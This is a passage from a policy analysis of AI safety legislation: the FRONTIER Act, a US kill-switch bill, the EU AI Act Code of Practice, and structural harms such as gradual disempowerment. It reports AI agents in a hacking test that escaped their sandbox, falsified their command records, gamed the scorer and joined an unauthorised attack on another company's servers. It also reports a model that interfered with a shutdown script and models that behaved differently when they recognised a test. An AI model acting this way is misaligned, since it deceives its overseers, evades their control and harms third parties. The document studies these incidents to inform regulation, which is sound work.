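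The word "probably" is needed because of the deception clause, which does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents at OpenAI developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

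The clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of an assigned target, so the exclusion might not have applied. But the falsified records were small trials, and the agents were reasoning about an automatic scorer, not human supervisors. A cautious company would have filed a report, but a company could also have defended not filing one. KQED's account of SB 53 treats the incident as falling outside the law.

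The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline could have made a practical difference. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The report would have been due on June 30 if the alert of June 27 met that standard, or on July 8 if the discovery of July 5 was the first event to meet it. June 30 was eleven days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

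But the bill does not define "loss of control". Security staff who saw hacking during a hacking test could have concluded that they still had control, and on June 27 they seem to have thought something like this. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a model has escaped control when it gets past the limits of its test environment.

The Commerce Department could also have done little with a report. Under the bill, officials would learn about small losses of control but could stop only those that threatened a catastrophe. The under secretary could have ordered a very large developer to get a new outside assessment, but to suspend the model, the secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. On July 5, the only evidence was one compromised service inside one company.

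### Why tests of capability are not enough

The 2024 Senate bill's evaluation would have measured uplift, which depends on what a model can do. Loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do without being asked. Khan objects that this has no accepted measure (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), and the objection looks stronger after July.

OpenAI's two models were comparable in scale and took the same kind of test, but the internal one, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. This suggests that its tendencies mattered as well as its skill, though the comparison was not controlled and the models may also have differed in ability. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model.

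Tendencies also depended on what other agents were doing. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. A tester who watched one agent working alone could have seen sensible behaviour and passed the model.

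Two competent testers could report very different figures for the same model, depending on how they set up the test. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when researchers added the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in the public version of ChatGPT.

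It is not obvious which figure a regulator should use. When measuring hacking skill, a tester can try several set-ups and record the best performance, because a determined attacker would do the same. For loss of control, testing the public product is the best way to measure the danger to customers, but testing the model with few safeguards is a better way to measure the danger inside the company, where the July attack happened. If a legislature set a limit on "dangerous autonomy" without specifying the test set-up, the regulator would have to choose one.

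A model may also behave differently when its reasoning identifies the situation as a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) tested a method of training models not to take covert actions. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% of trials to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and they acted covertly less often when it did. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

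The ExploitGym agents went further, because they read the test's published paper and code, inferred what the scorer would check, and tried to satisfy it. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but a regulator that publishes its tests, as Test 4 encourages, would give future models more accurate information. The regulator may need to publish its methods so that outside scientists can criticise them, but keep the specific questions secret.

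The same evidence is more encouraging about monitoring. The agents did not seem to try to hide their chains of thought, the text in which models work through a problem. OpenAI had not run its automatic monitors on these evaluations, but it found afterwards that they were very good at flagging the dangerous passages. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company improved its monitors with the incident in mind, but it suggests that watching a model at work may be more reliable than predicting its behaviour from a test score. Monitoring could become less reliable if models learn to reason less openly.

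### Listing events instead of capabilities

One response is to add loss of control to the hazard list by naming events that investigators can verify. The weights and deception clauses already do some of this. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a separate U.S. House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also require certain developers to report to the Commerce Department.

Definitions based on events do much better on Test 1 than definitions based on tendencies, because a regulator doesn't have to estimate what a model might do. It can check logs to establish whether an agent entered a computer system without permission. A workable list of events could include a model entering another organisation's systems without permission, taking administrator control of its developer's systems, or getting around a limit that staff have just repaired. The agents' behaviour would have qualified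 on May 26, when some used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, and again on June 26 and July 8.

The list would have to leave out minor misbehaviour. OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees in training consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. If every shortcut required a federal report, the important reports would be hard to find. Limiting the list to incidents involving other people's systems and administrator control would exclude most of these shortcuts.

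A harder problem is that reporting depends on monitoring. If the duty to report starts when the developer learns of an incident, a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or evaluation. A legislature could make such monitoring a legal duty and count the reporting deadline from when a reasonable monitor would have raised an alarm.

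Event reporting meets Test 4 if its purpose is to start an investigation. Outside experts can examine the logs and disagree with the company's account if they have access. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises with its permission, could not run the main model, and had to let the company redact non-public information from their report. They also wrote that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. An official with a legal right to the records would face much less of that pressure.

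Event reporting is weaker at preventing disaster, because something has to go wrong first. The smaller events at OpenAI began two months before the attack, which left plenty of time to act. With a more capable model, there might be no smaller events beforehand. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the METR investigators wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one.

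### Requiring an off switch

The other response is a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems whatever the danger, so it does not depend on predicting the hazard. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House on July 23. The printed text is dated July 13, the last day of the attack and eight days before the public learned whose agents were responsible.

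The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company sells access and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. Companies would report a "covered incident" within 15 days. After determining that one had occurred, the secretary could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.

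The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court after it was issued. Anthropic's later draft would instead require a judge's approval before an order took effect. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call (2026).

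The duty to have a shutdown switch does well on Test 1. The goal is specific, and an inspector can check it by asking a company to shut a system down during a drill and timing how long it takes. The inspector does not need a theory of why the system might become dangerous.

The power to order a shutdown does much worse. Unintended conduct counts as a covered incident once it causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But the term also includes interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring mechanism and any "loss-of-control scenario", none of which requires harm. The bill defines such a scenario as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)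 describes the bill as concerning systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the secretary would not have to find that a system could do so.

The secretary would also update the definitions of the covered companies and systems every year, and so decide whom the department regulates. An order could also require a company to suspend users whom the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. That power has little to do with losing control of an AI system, and it could let an official decide who may use a common tool for writing and research. Congress should remove this power if it wants the bill to pass Test 5.

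Despite this breadth, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and ExploitGym was a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the model left the sandbox, but the bill contains no such rule. Companies should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory, so the exclusion is useful, but it could be limited to the time a model stays inside the test environment.

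On Test 4, a shutdown is a familiar tool when a model runs only on its developer's computers, but the events of July show that it can be slow even then. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of July 19. According to its technical report, staff believed they had shut down every workload using that family of models by July 23, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. This happened even though the company was cooperating fully and had strong reasons to hurry. Drills would be useful mainly because they would force companies to track where each model is running.

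Shutting down one model may also leave its work in place. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found materials left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. A developer also cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

A switch might also fail if agents can reach its controls. In 2025, Palisade Research found that o3 interfered with a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Agents with administrator control of a cluster might be able to disable a switch that is only software running on it, whereas cutting power to a server does not depend on the model following an instruction. An inspector should therefore check which people and agents can alter the switch, as well as whether it works in a drill.

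OpenAI could have stopped the ExploitGym run on June 27, but its staff did not think they needed to. A law that requires the ability to shut a system down should therefore also specify when someone must use it. Congress could require a shutdown switch for every hazard but allow officials to order its use only after one of a short list of verifiable events. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its own staff, who are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

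## The EU Code of Practice: four named risks and a duty to look for others

Most of the American texts confine officials to a closed list, but the European Union combines a short list with a much wider duty. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce a broadly defined category of "systemic risks". A Code of Practice published in July 2025 names four risks that every signatory must assess and adds a procedure for finding others.

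### The law and the Code

Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

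Unlike SB 53's definition, the Act's sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives examples that include major accidents but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Code describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and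 security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more destructive;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
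- harmful manipulation, meaning the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The Code lists automated AI research as one way that people might lose control of AI, whereas Anthropic's draft bill leaves it out of the grounds for blocking a model.

Manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. Researchers can measure part of it by having people talk to a model and recording how far their opinions move. But the same skill can persuade smokers to quit or citizens not to vote, so persuasiveness alone does not establish harm. Somebody has to decide which changes of opinion count as distortion, and on a contested political subject that comes close to deciding which beliefs are sound. Under Test 5, only elected politicians should make that kind of choice.

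The Code limits the problem somewhat by covering only manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has also discussed how companies should identify manipulation scenarios.

### What the drafters moved, and who objected

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Their first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, Fortune (2025) reported, and the second referred instead to large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values. Both drafts also asked companies to consider large-scale discrimination.

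The third draft, published on March 11, 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), kept manipulation on the compulsory list and moved discrimination, privacy and other fundamental-rights risks to an optional list. A company would consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, and select it for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

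The drafters thought other laws dealt better with these risks. This makes some sense, because a company training a general model cannot know whether a bank will use it to reject loan applications, while the bank's regulator can find out. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the other laws left gaps. It pointed out that the Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. The risk assessments required by the EU's Digital Services Act cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

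CDT also disputed the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against people who used it.

The politicians who had negotiated the Act objected too. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the responsible commissioner that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. The eight signatories ranged from the centre-right to the Greens and included the Spanish minister who had represented national governments. They argued that a model's capabilities determine whether the Act covers it, and that the developer of a covered model must then assess every kind of systemic risk. But the definition of systemic risk they had negotiated requires a risk to be specific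 to high-impact capabilities, which weakens their argument.

In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that developers could refuse to tell companies building on their models about any optional risk the developers had not selected.

The final Code gave the objectors about half of what they wanted. It has no optional list, and signatories must search for risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But it does not restore discrimination as a named risk, and any other risk signatories find still counts only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters' reliance on other laws has become harder to defend. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the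 microscope* (2026).

### Following one unlisted risk through the Code

Suppose an AI assistant has 50 million regular users in the EU, and surveys suggest that many no longer check what it tells them about medicines, debts or contracts, and that some have stopped asking doctors or friends. This growing dependence on AI advice is not one of the Code's four named risks. It hardly counts as strategic distortion, because nobody set out to cause it.

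The developer first lists risks that might be systemic, drawing on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power, and dependence could plausibly fall under several of these. The developer must consider outside research, what it has learned from monitoring its own products, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. A developer that relies on the Code cannot lawfully skip this search to concentrate on biological weapons.

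Next it analyses each candidate. Dependence lacks some of the characteristics that the Code associates with systemic risk, since it develops slowly and no small group can set it off. But it has others, because the risk grows with the number of users and dependence might be very hard to reverse once people have lost the habit of checking or the local adviser has closed.

The developer must then judge the decisive question of whether dependence is specific to high-impact capabilities. It could argue that it is not, because people trusted search engines and weaker chatbots too. A critic could answer that people stop checking advice only when it is nearly always right, which only the best models achieve. Both positions are reasonable, and the developer is the first to choose between them.

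If the developer decides that dependence is not a systemic risk, the procedure ends there. The developer must describe its search for risks in a report to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions, which officials may request. But the Code does not expressly require the report to list each rejected risk with a reason. Outside evaluators may miss a risk that was wrongly left out, because the Code has them test for the risks the developer has identified. CDT criticised the same limit in the third draft.

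If the company decides that dependence is a systemic risk, it must write scenarios, such as a faulty update that gives the same wrong advice about a common medicine to millions of people in a week. It must also evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and keep monitoring after release. Under the Code, the estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. To evaluate the model, the company might usefully plant serious errors in the assistant's answers, with participants' consent to the trial, and measure how often long-term users notice them compared with new users.

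The developer must also say how much of the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For dependence, it may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. They probably do not, because the danger lies as much in people's habits as in the model. The developer might instead declare the risk acceptable as long as 70% of regular users catch a planted error. The Code does not set the figure at 70%, 95% or any other level. The developer has to justify its choice and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but people disagree about how much loss of judgement is acceptable in exchange for convenience, and the choice depends on that.

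If the company finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. It could make the assistant express doubt more clearly or refer users to a pharmacist for some questions, or it could restrict the release. Its report to the AI Office must then explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong.

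A conscientious company could use this procedure to address dependence seriously, but one that wanted to avoid the expense could argue that the word "specific" excludes dependence from the definition. Officials would then have to show that the company had misread it.

### Who holds the power in Brussels

Only the Commission enforces the rules for these models, through the AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe €1.2 billion, far above the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

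Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can require risk-reducing measures when its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That trigger uses the Act's broad definition of systemic risk, so the Commission's authority extends beyond the four named risks. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system might hurt more than a fine.

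National governments nominate the members of the European Commission, and the European Parliament approves them and can dismiss them all by a two-thirds vote. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. This makes the Commission, which houses the AI Office, much closer to Tucker's idea of an insulated agency than the US Commerce Department is. The AI Office also has the broadest remit of any regulator in these cases, and the delegation tests are hardest to pass when a regulator is both insulated and broad in remit.

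The rules for changing the coverage threshold keep elected politicians involved, though less actively than the American bills do. The Commission may raise or lower the 10^25 figure by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three. Under the 2024 Senate bill, nothing changes unless Congress votes. The European rule prevents legislative inaction, which ended the US chemical security program, from blocking a change, but it also allows a change to take effect even if Parliament pays it no attention.

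The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model does not. These provisions matter because the threshold is quickly becoming outdated. The experts who chaired work on the safety chapter assumed it would apply to between five and 15 companies. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

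Changing the list of four named risks is easier still, because the list is in the Code and not the Act. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A fifth risk could therefore become compulsory for signatories without either elected chamber having a formal chance to block it. The Act's definition would limit what the drafters could add, but it is broad enough to cover many politically disputed risks.

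### The Meroni doctrine

European law has its own limit on delegation, which dates from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left the running of a levy on scrap metal to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, a steel company in Milan, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice accepted that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court could check against objective criteria. But an institution could not delegate a wide discretion to make economic policy, because that would bring about "an actual transfer of responsibility".

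Judges and lawyers later applied the doctrine to the EU's own agencies, and for decades it discouraged legislators from giving them much power. The Court relaxed it in 2014, after Britain challenged a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority restrict short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the law limited its use. The agency could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border effects, and only if national regulators had failed to deal with it adequately, and its measures had to be temporary.

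*Meroni* still has some force. In a 2024 case on the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Court held that an EU agency's plan for winding up a bank became binding only through the Commission's endorsement.

None of this restrains the AI Office directly, because it is a department of the Commission and not a separate agency. The doctrine is meant to keep policy choices with the institutions that the treaties made responsible for them, including the Commission. The main limit on the Commission is a different rule, under which the legislature must settle the essential elements of a law itself and may delegate only the rest. Benifei and colleagues relied on that rule to argue that a code could not decide which risks the Act covers.

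Their argument is stronger politically than legally. A voluntary code cannot amend the Act, and only the courts can settle what the definition means. But if officials treat compliance with the Code as good enough, a narrow code will narrow enforcement, whatever the Act means.

*Meroni* would matter a great deal if the EU moved this work to an independent AI agency, which some people want because it would be further from trade disputes and industrial policy. A power to withdraw models whose risk to "society as a whole" was unacceptable would closely resemble the discretion that the Court refused to allow in 1958. A power to restrict models that a published test showed could help with biological weapons would be more like the short-selling power. Under EU law, then, an agency may need a narrow mandate to hold a strong power at all. The American "intelligible principle" test is much less strict.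 The drawback of a narrow mandate is that the open category would have to stay with the Commission, where political pressure is greatest, or disappear.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

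These were sensible places to start, since an official can find out fairly quickly whether an evaluation took place or a summary exists. We can learn little from them about how the office will treat a company that searched for societal risks and found none. That case would be much harder to bring, and the office is small. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began. The Code's chairs had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the office and can alert it to risks.

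Members of the public have less opportunity to raise these risks. The Commission's complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, as Help Net Security explains. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and insiders can report anonymously. A doctors' association that noticed patients following bad AI advice could write a letter, but it would have no formal right to complain that the developer had ignored the problem.

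The Code's incident reports are also a poor way to find slow harms. They work well for events like the Hugging Face attack, because a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI connected its agents to that attack on July 20, so its first report would have been due on July 25, at least for the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. Dependence on AI advice develops gradually, so no single event starts a reporting deadline. If a wrong answer injured someone, the company might report the injury but not the person's habit of relying on AI advice, which made the answer dangerous.

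Companies' frameworks suggest that naming a risk matters. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares several developers' frameworks with the Code's requirements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked most closely. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, published two months after the final Code, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The timing is what one would expect if companies give named risks a team and a budget, but it does not prove anything about Google's reasons. Neither framework set a threshold for dependence, discrimination or concentrated power. Both frameworks predate enforcement, and the ones companies send to the AI Office may go further, since the Code lets them publish only a summary.

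The Commission has a strong means of changing this because signatories must take account of relevant risk information the AI Office sends them. Officials could therefore ask every developer to consider dependence and explain its conclusion. The office could also publish guidance on what "specific" means. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* gave companies a checklist for deciding who inside the firm is responsible for systemic risk. Similar guidance on how to search for other risks would make it harder to dismiss a risk in one sentence.

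But if officials also decided how much dependence was acceptable, they would be making a value choice that the Code leaves to companies, and neither officials nor companies have a good claim to make it. The duty to look for other risks is much easier to defend. Requiring a company to study a diffuse risk, publish what it found and explain why it rejected other candidate risks does not commit anyone to a view of how people should live, whereas withdrawing a popular assistant because Europeans rely on it too much would. Parliament and the Council already have three months to object to a change in the computing threshold. The EU could keep the open category for investigation and disclosure, and give them the same period to object before a new kind of societal risk became a ground for taking a model off the market.

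## Structural harms: what happens to risks left to the legislature

EU officials can at least ask a company to study a slow harm such as dependence on AI advice. Most of the American proposals would leave that harm, along with lost jobs and concentrated power, entirely to elected legislatures. Defenders of narrow mandates want this, but critics think it would leave some of the largest dangers to institutions that may never address them.

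### Harm without a culprit or a fault

People often sort AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Policy then focuses on that step too, by restricting access, improving the engineering or punishing the culprit.

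A structural risk comes from the way a technology changes what sensible people have reason to do. One way to recognise it is that it would have been about as large even if one person had behaved better, whereas a more careful engineer might have prevented an accident.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before World War I. Its timetables interlocked, so armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed view, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains worked as intended. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country track another's missile submarines. Fearing that it could no longer retaliate after an attack, the second country might strike first in a crisis, perhaps without using any AI in the fighting. The article also mentions monopoly, displaced workers and the erosion of privacy,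 which can also happen without an accident or obvious misuse.

Some ordinary accidents also have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and early commentary blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit at the time. A regulator confined to listed hazards can still deal with a case like this, because investigators can work backwards from the crash, but it has no such starting point when structural causes do harm without an accident.

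### How people could lose influence gradually

The most developed account of such a harm is Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply would remove that need, which would weaken people's ability to steer them.

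This could happen without an incident. Suppose a country's government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. Over 15 years, companies replace most of their staff with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs. Taxes on wages shrink to 20% of revenue, and a few dozen AI companies pay most of the rest. The finance minister can now neglect schools with little loss of revenue, because they no longer train many taxpayers, but upsetting the AI companies would put much of it at risk. Ministries use AI to draft laws and assess benefit claims, until few officials could do the work without it. Elections still take place, but strikes no longer bring work to a halt, so the government loses little by ignoring them.

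Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue. Their rulers can keep the loyalty of elites and soldiers by sharing out the money, and depend less on everyone else's cooperation. AI could reduce that dependence further, because even a dictator with oil needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

No company in the example broke a rule, and no single day stands out as the point when things went wrong. An official applying SB 53's definition could watch all 15 years without finding a catastrophe. Each decision made sense to the person who made it, and anyone who refused to make it would probably have lost business to someone who did.

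Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI profits to pay every citizen an income would protect living standards, but would also make citizens depend on the state just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. They also distinguish between a relative loss of influence, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, and an absolute one, in which they can no longer afford necessities. The relative loss would be harder to notice, since ordinary economic statistics might look excellent.

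This argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, so it cannot establish how likely the outcome is. Research on present-day use has begun to look for early signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the teams' output drifts away from what their human members value but still wins customers, economically important work could drift the same way. The study adds that deferring to an assistant is not in itself a problem.

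*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many systems, with no single defining event. Much of the risk management would therefore have to happen downstream, in decisions about how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs. This is a problem for every law that regulates frontier developers, because adding "structural harm" to its list of hazards would give the regulator power over perhaps five companies, while the harm would come from the choices of millions of employers, officials and customers.

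### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these accounts leave out opposition. They describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as when rich companies buy influence and use it to grow richer. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight, and a trend may stall or reverse.

The November 2026 US elections give this criticism some support. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending proposals, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 state and local measures to restrict data centres. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes measures to protect electricity customers from costs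 that data centres create.

But voters can see a data centre and put a figure on its effect on their electricity bills. The relative loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would give them much less to campaign against. Jedlička instead expects that fear of what AI is about to become could cause a sudden social upheaval, and politicians might then make structural policy in a hurry.

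### Why the delegation tests leave this to politicians

Preventing mass unemployment from AI requires deciding how heavily to tax AI companies, who should receive the money, and how much economic growth to give up. Test 5 reserves such choices for elected politicians. An insulated agency with the power to slow automation would be choosing between the interests of workers, customers and shareholders without a mandate from any of them.

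Concentrated power and dependence also raise questions of value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which people survive, and perhaps prosper, but have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. It acknowledges that identifying this state involves value judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Two citizens could agree on every fact about a country that AI governs competently and still disagree about whether that outcome was a disaster.

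Structural harms also do badly on the other tests. No legislature has written a goal for "human influence" that an overseer could monitor. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so a legislature has no proven tools to give an agency (Test 4).

This is a good reason not to give an insulated agency power over structural harm. It is a weaker reason to trust the legislature with it, because it assumes that elected politicians will remain able and willing to act. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, structural harm weakens both their ability and their willingness. Voters would have less economic weight, companies would have more money for lobbying, and ministers would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass. If a democracy waited until the damage was plain, its politicians might no longer answer mainly to voters.

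The gains from automation arrive first and the loss of influence comes later, which looks like the commitment problem in Test 3. But as Tucker warned, such a problem is not enough to justify delegation. The better remedy is for politicians to act early, while they still depend on voters, and whether they do so can be checked in the public record.

### What legislatures did in 2025 and 2026

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, reports that American state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025. Many concerned algorithmic bias, while newer ones covered subjects such as copyright, deepfakes, manipulation and loss of control. An introduced bill shows that a legislator is interested, but most never become law.

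California did pass laws that touch on dependence and jobs. SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. In the same month, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software in discipline and dismissal. On September 30, 2026, he signed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, CBS News reported. Elected officials argued about a question of fairness in public and settled it, which is roughly how defenders of narrow mandates hope politics will work. But the ban does not protect workers when a human manager decides to replace them with AI.

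Congress did much less. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV after the midterms, it had taken little action, and the Republicans who led both chambers had focused mostly on innovation. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and build safeguards around it. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

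The UK Parliament loosened one relevant protection in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows organisations to make more decisions about people entirely by software, although people can still contest such a decision and ask for human review. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) reported that a separate bill on frontier AI was then in preparation. The government's AI update of September 7, 2026, listed no such bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

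Concentrated power is the hardest of the three subjects to trace through new statutes, because both countries can use general competition law against an AI company. That law deals with market power and barely addresses a company's influence over politicians or a government that no longer needs its citizens' work.

The laws that legislators did pass suggest that they respond to harms with an identifiable victim, such as a teenager attached to a chatbot or an employee fired by a program. These cases are the visible part of slower changes, and laws about them are worth having. But a legislature that waits for such cases will miss much the same harms as a statute that requires a single incident. State legislatures have also been more active than Congress, so a federal preemption clause broader than the federal mandate would weaken the part of the system that works best.

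### The Congress that meets in January

Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on workers' welfare and civil rights as well as safety. With a Republican still in the White House, the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

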